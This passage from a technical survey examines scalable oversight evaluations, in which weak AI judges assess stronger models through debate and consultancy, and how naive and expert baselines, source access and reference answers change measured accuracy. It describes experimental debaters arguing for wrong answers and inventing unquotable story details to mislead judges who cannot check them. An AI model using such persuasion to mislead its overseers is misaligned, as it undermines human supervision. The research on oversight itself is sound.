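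In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested four judges, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, on questions about an article, with and without access to it. Every judge, including the weakest, did best when it could read the article. Stronger judges also tended to be more accurate under the same conditions.

If the judge is the model being evaluated, the naive condition is a closed-book multiple-choice test with two options. The expert condition is the ceiling described earlier, in which the model has the answer passage in its prompt. The guessing correction for two options is K = 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 67% would correspond to knowing 34% of the answers.

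### The questions in QuALITY

Most of these experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish et al., 2021), a reading comprehension dataset of 6,737 four-option questions about texts averaging around 5,200 tokens. About three quarters of the questions are about stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The stories are mostly science fiction and mostly date from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest of the questions are about magazine articles and other nonfiction.

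One question is what a character called Russell fears most. The options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone (the correct answer), and living forever.

Pang and colleagues hired writers to read each text in full and write ten questions about it. Five other people then read each question and its options, searched the text for 40 seconds, and had five more seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five people answered with no time limit. The dataset includes a question only if most annotators agreed on its answer and considered it unambiguous. If most of the timed readers chose wrongly, the question went into the hard subset, which makes up about half of the dataset.

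The stories suit a comparison of naive and expert judges because they are fictional, so a judge can't work out Russell's fears from general knowledge. Skimming doesn't help much either. The untimed readers rated 81% of the hard questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context. A program that picks the option sharing the most words with the text is right 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The untimed readers also marked the most tempting wrong option, so experimenters can reduce each question to two plausible answers, which raises the chance level to 50%.

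### What a naive score above 50% can mean

A naive judge may do better than chance because it has memorised the text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) consider it likely that GPT-4's training text includes the stories they used, which are free to download from Project Gutenberg. A model that has memorised a story has some of an expert judge's information even when its prompt contains only the question.

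A judge may also be able to guess the answer. Being lost and alone is a more common fear than living forever, so someone who has never heard of Russell might well choose that answer. Or the judge may have learned the fact elsewhere. This is likely for BoolQ, the yes-or-no questions discussed earlier, whose articles come from Wikipedia. Kenton and colleagues note that the article may be unnecessary for these questions.

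A measurement of factual knowledge should include remembered text and general knowledge but exclude good guesses. An evaluator could estimate how much guessing contributes by giving the questions to people who have never read the texts. The evaluator could also use newly written stories, which the model cannot have seen in training. If the model does clearly better on the old stories than on new ones of similar difficulty, memory is the most likely explanation.

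A model that scores near 50% may still have stored some of the text. The hard questions often require combining several parts of a story, so a model could remember many sentences and still choose wrongly. Asking it to complete passages, as in WikiProfile, would test more directly what it has stored.

Pretrained models have another problem with this format. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Base, the pretrained version of GPT-4, choose between two answers, it always chose option A, whichever answer that was. If the correct answer is in each position equally often, such a model scores exactly 50% regardless of what it knows. An evaluator could instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each answer.

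### Naive and expert scores from Khan and colleagues

Khan and colleagues used only questions about Gutenberg stories. They kept a question only if every untimed reader had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, while fewer than half of the timed readers had answered it correctly. The question also had to require more than minimal context, and the question writer's answer had to match the majority's. The judge chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

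For human judges, the researchers also removed questions that would not work with two options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. They never used the same story twice with these judges, who might remember it from an earlier question.

Model judges answered every question twice, once with the two answer choices in each order. A judge that picks A 70% of the time regardless of what A says would score 70% if the correct answer were always A, but would average 50% over both orders. This matters because, according to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used a single order. Kenton and colleagues found that placing the answers at random gave about the same average accuracy as asking twice, with half as many queries.

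Without the story, models were right 48% of the time and people 60%. With the full story, models scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues did not test people with the story, and used 89% from Pang and colleagues as the human ceiling.

### A higher naive score from Radhakrishnan

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) tested a naive judge, which he calls a "blind judge", on 500 two-choice QuALITY questions. The judge, a fine-tuned version of Claude 2, scored 67.2%.

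Radhakrishnan then trained this judge on the correct answers to 1,586 other questions, still without the texts. It scored 66.0% after 25 training steps and 67.0% after 50. He thought the judge had only memorised the training answers. The result also suggests that the options contained no simple new cue, such as the length of the correct answer, that the judge could learn from these examples.

He also proposed a stricter floor, a naive judge that reasons before answering and possibly takes a majority vote over several samples. When a judge reads long arguments before choosing, some of its advantage over a judge that answers immediately might come from extra reasoning rather than information about the story. The stricter floor would help separate the two. The blind judge in his results had to answer directly, so the published scores don't rule this out.

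### How precise these scores are

If a judge answers n randomly chosen questions and gets a share p right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of the time, the score over all questions of the same kind will lie within roughly two standard errors of the measured score. Khan and colleagues do not make it entirely clear how many questions their main model scores are based on. It is probably the 47 that their human judges also saw, because they describe a separate set of 400 as about eight times larger. The table shows both possibilities.

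| Score | Questions | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive models, 48% | 47 | ±14 |
| Naive models, 48% | 400 | ±5 |
| Naive people, 60% | 24 | ±4 to ±20 |
| Naive Claude 2, 67% | 500 | ±4 |
| Expert models, 92.5% | 47 | ±8 |

Asking a model each question in both orders adds judgements but no new questions, so n remains the number of questions. The human score is harder to assess because it comes from 480 judgements on only 24 questions. Its margin of error would be about 4 points if the judgements were independent and about 20 if everyone chose the same answer to each question. The actual margin is between these, so the human score may not reflect a real advantage over guessing.

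Guessing could explain the models' 48% but not Radhakrishnan's 67%. The 19-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since its margin of error is about 15 points with 47 questions and 6 points with 400.

### Why the naive scores might differ

Neither study tested the reasons for the difference, so any explanation is a conjecture. The most obvious candidate is the choice of questions. Radhakrishnan's 500 test questions and 1,586 training questions add up to 2,086, exactly the number in QuALITY's development set. About half of that set is easy, and about a quarter of it concerns magazine articles and other nonfiction. If he used the whole set, general knowledge could have helped with some questions. (The prompt for his judges describes every question as hard, which is evidence against this.)

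Easy questions may also be easier to guess. A timed reader who fails to find the relevant passage has to pick the most plausible-looking option. If that option is correct, the question is more likely to end up in the easy half. Selecting hard questions therefore tends to remove those with guessable answers, and could even lower a naive judge's accuracy below 50%.

The mix of questions probably does not fully explain the difference. A naive judge that scored 50% on the hard half would need about 85% on the easy half to average 67%, which is high for a judge that has not seen the text. The models also differed, and Claude 2 may have remembered more of the stories or been better at guessing. Giving both models the same questions would show how much the choice of questions matters.

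### Partial access through debate and consultancy

Judges who learn about the text from someone who has read it fall between naive and expert judges. In debate, two experts who can read and quote the text argue for opposite answers. The judge reads their arguments and quotations, then chooses an answer.

In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time. The judge can question the expert before choosing an answer.

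Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. People played all the roles, and the questions were about science fiction stories from QuALITY. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 took the experts' place.

Before the experts presented their arguments, judges stated how likely they considered each answer. In 91% of debates, they gave both answers a probability between 45% and 55%. This supports a floor near 50%, although these probabilities don't measure the judges' accuracy, since someone who feels completely unsure may still guess correctly more than half the time.

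In each round, the experts could show the judge at most 1.8% of an average story. Over enough rounds, though, they could reveal the whole text and turn the judge into an expert. Michael and colleagues therefore scored judges by

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability that the judge gives the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge extends the session. A judge who stays at 50% and stops immediately scores −1. One who extends the session four times and reaches 90% scores about −0.35. For that judge, another round is worthwhile only if it can be expected to raise the probability to about 93% or more.

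Quotations seem to account for most of the benefit. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, software checked each quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified. Judges did worst when experts could only argue, better when experts could argue and quote, and best when judges saw only quotations. An expert who defends the wrong answer without having to quote can make up a version of the story in which that answer is true, and a judge who has not read the story cannot check it.

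Earlier experiments found no benefit from debate on hard reading comprehension questions. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people who had not read the full text one argument for each answer. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of counter-arguments. People did about equally well with and without the arguments. Without the comparison to unaided people, an accuracy above 50% after a debate might have looked like a success.

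### The share of the gap recovered

To compare different kinds of help, researchers calculate how much of the distance between floor and ceiling the judge covers:

(aided − naive) / (expert − naive).

The formula introduced earlier for restating an accuracy relative to a floor and a ceiling also applies to a judge with partial access to the text. For the model judges in Khan and colleagues' study, debate closes (75.6 − 48)/(92.5 − 48), or 62%, of the gap between naive and expert accuracy. The table shows the same calculation for consultancy and for human judges.

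| Judge and help | Naive (%) | Aided (%) | Expert (%) | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, debate | 48 | 75.6 | 92.5 | 62 |
| Models, consultancy | 48 | 54 | 92.5 | 13 |
| People, debate | 60 | 88 | 89 | 97 |
| People, consultancy | 60 | 78 | 89 | 62 |

Khan and colleagues report a share of 60% for debate with model judges on their larger set of 400 questions, close to the figure in the first row. The result is still sensitive to the naive score. With the other scores unchanged, a naive score of 40% would raise the share to 68%, and one of 56% would lower it to 54%.

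The 97% for people is much less reliable. It suggests that debate is almost as good as reading the story, but the 89% ceiling comes from a different test. Pang and colleagues had three new annotators answer each question in a sample and took the majority vote. The annotators chose among four options rather than two, and the hard questions had not passed the stricter selection that Khan and colleagues used. Both differences make 89% too low as a ceiling for the debate questions. The majority vote raises the figure, because three people together usually do better than one. If their errors were independent, annotators who were each right about 80% of the time would score 89% by majority vote.

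Khan and colleagues expect the true human ceiling to be above 89%, since every untimed reader had answered the selected questions correctly. If the ceiling were 100%, debate would recover 70% of the gap and consultancy 45%. The floor, which is the naive human score, is also uncertain because it comes from 24 questions that were not among the 47 used for the debates.

Raw accuracy can be misleading when naive judges score differently in two studies. Radhakrishnan's judge scored 77.7% after training to judge arguments about QuALITY questions, slightly more than the 75.6% from Khan and colleagues. But it scored only 11 points above the naive judge, compared with a 28-point gain in the other study. Radhakrishnan's accuracy tables contain no expert score, so readers can't use them to calculate how much of the gap between naive and expert accuracy the judge closed.

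Before training, the judge that saw the arguments scored 73.1%, about 6 points above the naive judge. After training, the gap widened to 11 points. Because the naive judge did not improve with training, the wider gap probably reflects better use of the arguments rather than better guesses about the options.

Question difficulty affects raw scores similarly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) divided questions into easy and hard ones. Judges in debates were right on 82.5% of the easy questions and 65.7% of the hard ones, but the advantage over consultancy with a single expert was 9 points in both groups.

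### When no text is hidden

If the judge can see everything that the debaters can, they have no hidden passage to reveal, so any benefit from debate must come from better reasoning or from knowledge the judge lacks. The naive floor, which here is the judge's accuracy when answering alone, can then be much higher than 50%.

Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations across nine sets of 128 questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than when answering alone.

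Results were mixed on questions without an article, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), while the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate than when they answered alone. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate beat the best result from a single model on only one of ten benchmarks.

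In Kenton and colleagues' study, debate also led to more accurate judgements than consultancy on these questions. Someone who saw only that comparison would conclude that debate helps, even if the judge would have been more accurate answering alone. Consultancy is a weak baseline because half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured the floor by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments. For example, a judge had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and neither had a source text hidden from the judge.

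The table shows the results for people and for two model judges that the researchers did not prompt to hold a particular belief beforehand.

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | Change (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | −6.31 | .068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | +5.55 | .044 |
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | +16.3 | .028 |

People's accuracy rose by 16 points after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell. The decline could be due to chance, but there is no evidence that debate helped the model. Without the scores from before the debate, its accuracy of 79% would make debate look far more useful to it than to people.

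GPT-5.2 started at almost the same level and did improve, making about a third fewer errors, so a high baseline doesn't prevent debate from helping. But the researchers ran more than 40 experiments with model judges, so a single p-value just below .05 is weak evidence. They describe the overall results for models as mixed.

The human floor is below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, which makes them more likely to choose a false statement about its details. A group with different beliefs would have a different floor. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. It recorded their judgements before and after each session, and found that debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy in both groups.

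### Checking solutions to code and logic problems

Debate can clearly help when the task is to check a solution that the judge can see. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argued for its own solution and there was no critic.

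The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a verdict is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right and the share of solutions that should receive that verdict and do. If 62.5% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 62.5%. Its F1 is 0.77 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

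The last column shows how much higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone (%) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2 | +14.0 or +7.3, depending on the prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 | +14.0 |
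| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

The closest equivalent to a naive judge here is one that sees the problem and the proposed solution but no arguments. The judge's ability to solve the problems is the wrong lower baseline, because checking a solution is a different task from finding one. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the logic problems but could still use a critic's objection to reject a wrong solution.

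Elasky and colleagues found that consultancy made judges more willing to accept the proposer's solution, whether it was right or wrong. Part of debate's advantage over consultancy could therefore come from avoiding that harm, so measuring how much debate adds requires a comparison with a judge that sees no arguments.

The same floor, the judge's accuracy without any arguments, may help explain which pairings benefited from debate. From only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate works when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checks the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges checked the solution much less often once a critic was involved.

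## Judging free answers with and without the source

A judge grading a free answer sees only the question and that one answer, unless the evaluator adds a reference answer, the source text or both. In one experiment, judges that were barely better than chance became fairly good when given the source text. In another, retrieved passages made almost no difference to a stronger judge.

### Errors visible in the answer itself

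A judge with neither a reference nor a source can only compare the answer with its own knowledge. If it never learned who designed the lighthouse at Verrin, it cannot work out the name by reasoning.

Suppose the history of Verrin states that Ilse Marand designed the lighthouse at nineteen, that it opened in 1871, and that the town had turned down a design by Oskar Dell. The reference answer is "Ilse Marand". The table shows whether a careful judge who knows nothing else about Verrin could catch each wrong answer.

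| Wrong answer | Answer alone | With the reference | With the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ilse Marand, who died in 1860 and drew the plans in 1868" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Ilse Marand, who built it 900 metres tall" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Oskar Dell" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Ilse Marand, and it opened in 1874" | No | No | Yes |

The first answer contradicts itself, and the second contradicts common knowledge about buildings. The other two sound like good answers, so the judge may wrongly accept them. The judge may also wrongly reject "Ilse Marand, at the age of nineteen", which is correct but sounds unlikely.

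*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages, with errors marked by people. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the model replied that the passages did not contain enough information to determine it. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

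Checking an answer for internal contradictions does not find errors like this. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a program that looks for such contradictions. False alarms fell by about two thirds, but the share of marked errors that the judge found also fell, from 65% to 30%, because most of the wrong answers were internally consistent.

A model that judges answers without a reference relies partly on its own knowledge. For *No Free Labels* (2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with long reference answers and graded 1,200 model responses to these and other questions. Model judges without a reference agreed closely with the professionals only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. Such a judge depends on recall, as does the model it grades, so it is least useful on the rare facts that are hardest to check in other ways.

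### Balanced accuracy with and without the source

Where the test data label each sentence or claim as right or wrong, Kumar and colleagues measure a judge by its balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of wrong answers rejected + share of correct answers accepted).

This is one minus the balanced error used earlier to compare graders. A judge that accepts everything scores 0.5, whatever the mix of answers.

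Three judges assessed whether each of 1,100 claims from 11 datasets was supported, and half of the claims were. The model and prompt stayed the same, and only the judge's access to the source document changed. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive of the three judges, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but performed little better. At least among these models, using a more expensive judge did not make up for withholding the source. On RAGTruth, Opus 4.8 located errors with an F1 score of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with it.

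The gap of about 20 points is probably larger than it would be in a test of factual knowledge. The labels record whether a document supports a claim, and a true claim may not appear in its document. If a judge accepts such a claim because it is true, its answer is scored as an error. Some of the gap therefore comes from not having the document rather than from failing to recognise false claims.

The source also helped much less in some settings. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on answers in a dialogue, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge could not use a source that long.

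This study comes from a company, Hosho, which employs all three researchers. They recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet check when the predictions were made. But they report their failures in detail. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the thresholds set in advance.

### When a reference helps and when it hurts

Kumar and colleagues ran all four conditions on two tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first task was to find the false sentences in news summaries, with the article as the source and a human-written summary as the reference. The second was to decide whether answers to questions with a single correct answer were right. In the second task, the judge always saw the question, and the source was a short text containing the answer.

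| The judge also sees | Summaries: false sentences flagged (%) | Summaries: correct sentences flagged (%) | Summaries: balanced accuracy | Single-answer questions: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 | 80 | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference | 95 | 85 | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source | 84 | 31 | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 93 | 70 | 0.618 | 0.903 |

Giving the judge the article made it flag fewer correct sentences in summaries, but did not help it find more errors. Adding the reference summary undid most of this improvement. A reference summary is one of many acceptable summaries, so a correct sentence can look unsupported if the reference leaves out what it describes. The judge could have checked such sentences against the article, but it seems to have relied mainly on the reference, perhaps because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one.

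On questions with one correct answer, the reference answer helped the judge most, and adding the source brought no improvement. Some of the reference answer's advantage is almost automatic, since a correct answer repeats it. Wrong answers allow a fairer comparison, and the judge caught 88% of them with the reference answer and 85% with the source. Kumar and colleagues had not planned this second experiment, but they repeated it twice with nearly the same results.

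The 0.645 in the first row should not be read as a general floor. Hiding the question as well raised balanced accuracy by 0.145, to about 0.79. A judge given neither question nor source can only go by how an answer reads, so the wrong answers in this test must differ from the right ones in style or plausibility. Wrong answers sampled from a pretrained model may not differ in this way.

Most tests of factual knowledge ask for a single short answer, so a reference answer will usually work better than a source. A source becomes useful when the list of reference answers is incomplete. Feng and colleagues tested this by running their grader, FactForm, without its note of retrieved facts, leaving it only the reference answers and its own knowledge. It rejected 11.5% of correct answers, compared with 8.2% with the note. The difference was largest among answers that the original reference-based labels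 had marked incorrect.

A judge given a reference does not always follow it. Lee et al. (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the judge had learned in training. Relying on training over the reference would help a judge grade answers about the largest city in Ohio, where the list was out of date, but would cause errors wherever the judge had learned the wrong answer.

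### How much of the source a judge needs

A judge may need only a small part of the source, provided it is the right part. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, so it kept 98% of its recall. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which is why the test missed its threshold.

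Removing those sentences and leaving the other 89% of the source nearly tripled the false complaints. Mixing the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, lowering recall by 2 to 5 points. The improvement with the smallest drawback was to number the source sentences and require the judge to cite one for each complaint, which cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 and lowered recall by half a point.

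Giving the judge the wrong source is worse than giving it a diluted one. When Kumar and colleagues swapped in a text that belonged to a different question, the judge found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no source, but its false complaints also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge caught more real errors because it made more objections overall.

The 11% figure has two limitations. First, each RAGTruth source is only a few retrieved passages, and the result did not hold for longer texts. On summaries of long documents, providing a preselected set of evidence changed balanced accuracy from 0.692 to 0.680. Second, the recall figures depend on a small language model that checked whether each complaint identified a marked error. On a larger RAGTruth sample, recall measured this way rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it, but recall measured by matching quoted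 text fell from 95% to 92%. The balanced accuracies for the 1,100 claims don't have this second problem, because the judge's verdict can be compared directly with the label.

### Retrieved passages and a computed answer key

In all of these experiments, the evaluator already had the right source. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested judges in a harder setting, where someone has to find the evidence first. Their 755 questions are about perovskite solar cells, and a program computed every correct answer from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Some questions require a single figure from one paper, while others require a count, median or trend across many papers.

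Qwen3-14B answered each question in six ways. One was closed-book, four used retrieved text, and one used both retrieved text and database queries. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. Three judges then graded the answers using the computed key, up to eight retrieved passages (plus any database queries and their results), or no reference material. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it.

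| Judge | Also sees | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.988 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9 | 33.2 | 0.790 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11.1 | 30.7 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 10.3 | 16.6 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1 | 40.9 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 45.7 | 41.1 | 0.566 |
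| Qwen3-8B | Key | 17.0 | 7.3 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6 | 44.5 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 58.0 | 22.4 | 0.598 |

The passages helped the two weaker judges somewhat and Claude not at all. Eight passages cannot cover the hundreds of papers behind a median, which explains the result for those questions. But on single-paper questions, Claude still accepted 30.0% of the wrong answers with the passages, compared with 35.0% without them. A paper on solar cells usually lists efficiencies for several devices, including control cells and unimproved versions, so a judge may not be able to tell which device a passage is describing when it mentions 16.5%.

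Results on medical answers are consistent with this. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports low recall and F1 even for the strongest models when a system has to search for evidence about each claim. In many fact-checking datasets, the documents were collected around the claims, so the right passage is easy to find. Outside such datasets, the evidence may be missing or only partly relevant, as when a claim is about patients in general but the study covered men aged 18 to 65. An evaluator that already has the relevant text may see gains as large as those Kumar and colleagues found.

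The closed-book answers are the closest to what a test of factual knowledge collects, but only 4.2% of them were correct. Without an answer key, Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%, which would have put measured accuracy at at least 65% and 87%, respectively. Both ranked closed-book answering as the best of the six methods, when it was the worst. Qwen3-14B had also generated the answers, so it may have judged its own errors to be correct, although the smaller Qwen3-8B accepted even more wrong answers.

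### What decides the direction of the error

Without a key, Claude Opus 5.5 was strict, rejecting 30.7% of the correct answers (about 280) and accepting 11.1% of the wrong ones (about 400). It accepted more wrong answers than it rejected correct ones only because wrong answers were much more common. In experiments covering three languages, Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found instead that judges gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human grades for some of the answers generally supported the new verdicts.

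Other studies also disagree. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that 12 judge models gave mostly high ratings to responses shown in isolation, though they were rating general quality, not factual correctness. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), judges rated answers known to be correct 4 or 5 out of 5 in 97.5% of cases when they had the correct answer for reference, but in only 73.3% when they did not. Without the reference, the judges were too strict, though only mildly, since a rating of 3 is not a rejection.

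Thakur and colleagues model a judge with two probabilities. P_c, the probability of a right verdict, is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. P₊, the probability that the judge otherwise accepts the answer, is the acceptance rate for wrong answers divided by 1 − P_c. The table applies this model to the rates that Han and colleagues published.

| Judge without a key | Answers | P_c | P₊ |
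|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | All | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with retrieved material | All | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | From database queries | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The retrieved material did not change Claude's P_c but made Claude slightly more likely to reject answers. The direction of a judge's error depends on P₊, which describes how it rules when it cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Given the same answers and prompt, Claude tends to reject in these cases, while Qwen3-8B tends to accept.

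The rate at which a single judge accepts wrong answers also varies with the kind of answer. Claude accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries, but only 6–11% of those based on retrieved text. The query-based answers were also correct far more often, so Claude may have been right to accept them more often, but it could not reliably pick out the wrong ones. When Claude was shown the queries, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers, because it could then spot mistakes such as computing a mean where the question asked for a median. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8%.

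The instructions probably matter too. A judge asked to look for faults will report some, but it is unlikely to mark down a fluent response when asked for an overall rating. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a list of error types to look for and, for summaries, counted any error it reported in at least one of three attempts. Without the article, the judge flagged 80% of correct sentences.

The judge's verdicts may also depend on whether it has formed its own answer. In the test with single-answer questions, the judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw the answer alone and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and reject anything different, though this is not certain because the two prompts also differed in wording. If they are right, a judge that comes up with a wrong answer will tend to reject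 correct ones, and a judge that comes up with none will tend to accept whatever sounds plausible.

Such results can't provide a general correction for judging without a reference, because even the direction of the error changes with the judge, the answers and the prompt. Kranti and Vajjala recommend first testing a judge on a sample of answers with references, which at least shows which way that judge errs on that sample.

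### Long answers, from FActScore to its successors

An evaluator can also ask a model for everything it knows about a subject. There is no single reference for such an answer, and a verdict on the whole text is of little use when it mixes true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split the text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked each one against a source. The score of a response y is

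f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (number of atomic facts in y),

and a model's score is the average over the prompts that it does not decline.

FActScore asked three post-trained systems for biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 atomic facts each, and Wikipedia supported an average of 58.3% of them. This share was 16% for the rarest people and 80% for the best known. Facts later in a biography were also less accurate, which a short-answer test would miss.

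People did this first round of checking, at about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues then built an automatic version, in which a language model splits the text into facts, a search retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a model decides whether the passages support each fact. They compared it with other methods, including one that used no knowledge source, and reported an error rate below 2% for their best estimator with retrieval. This is the error in the overall score, so facts wrongly marked as supported can cancel out facts wrongly marked as unsupported. The models are now long out of date, but the design is still in use.

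Later methods still split answers into claims and check them, but they do each step differently. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes that FActScore's way of extracting facts suits only biographies. SAFE (2024) works on other subjects. It rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, drops those it classifies as irrelevant, and checks the rest with web searches. However, the relevance check removes many claims that could have been verified. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and searches the web for each one.

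VeriScore addresses another weakness of FActScore, which rewards a model for writing little. If a response contains A claims, S of them supported, and K is the number of correct claims one would expect on such a subject, then

P = S/A, R = min(S/K, 1), and the score is 2PR/(P + R).

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this as its main measure and calls P factuality and R helpfulness. With K = 20, a model that makes 5 claims and gets all of them right scores 0.40. One that makes 25 claims and gets 15 right scores 0.67, although its precision is 60%. The second model should rank higher in a measurement of knowledge, since it produced three times as many true facts. The measure's weakness is that someone has to choose K. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore leaves out R and reports the number of supported claims next to the precision.

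Checking every claim with a search is slow and expensive, and the newest methods try to avoid it. FaStFact, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes among its baselines, lets the judge settle claims without a search when it is confident. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to group related claims, decide by confidence which ones need a search, and store the evidence for reuse. For claims that skip the search, the judge again relies on its own knowledge. This saves money when its confidence is justified, but if the judge is confident in a false claim, perhaps because it shares an error with the model it grades, the claim would pass unchecked.

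These scores measure whether a source supports a statement, as with the claims that Kumar and colleagues used. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from one system and found that a rater had to read the whole Wikipedia page to reject about a quarter of them, often because the page lacked something it would be expected to mention. Such facts could also be true but missing from the page. The score is therefore a conservative estimate for a pretrained model, which may have been trained on text about a person from many sources besides Wikipedia.

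### Human raters

People's judgments of free answers also depend on the material they have. Raters in three of these studies had different material, and their agreement can be compared on roughly the same scale.

| Raters | What they used | Two raters agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Graders in Thakur and colleagues' study | Reference answers | About 97 |
| Freelancers in FActScore | Wikipedia | 88–96 |
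| Volunteers in Feng and colleagues' study | Facts they looked up themselves | 89 |

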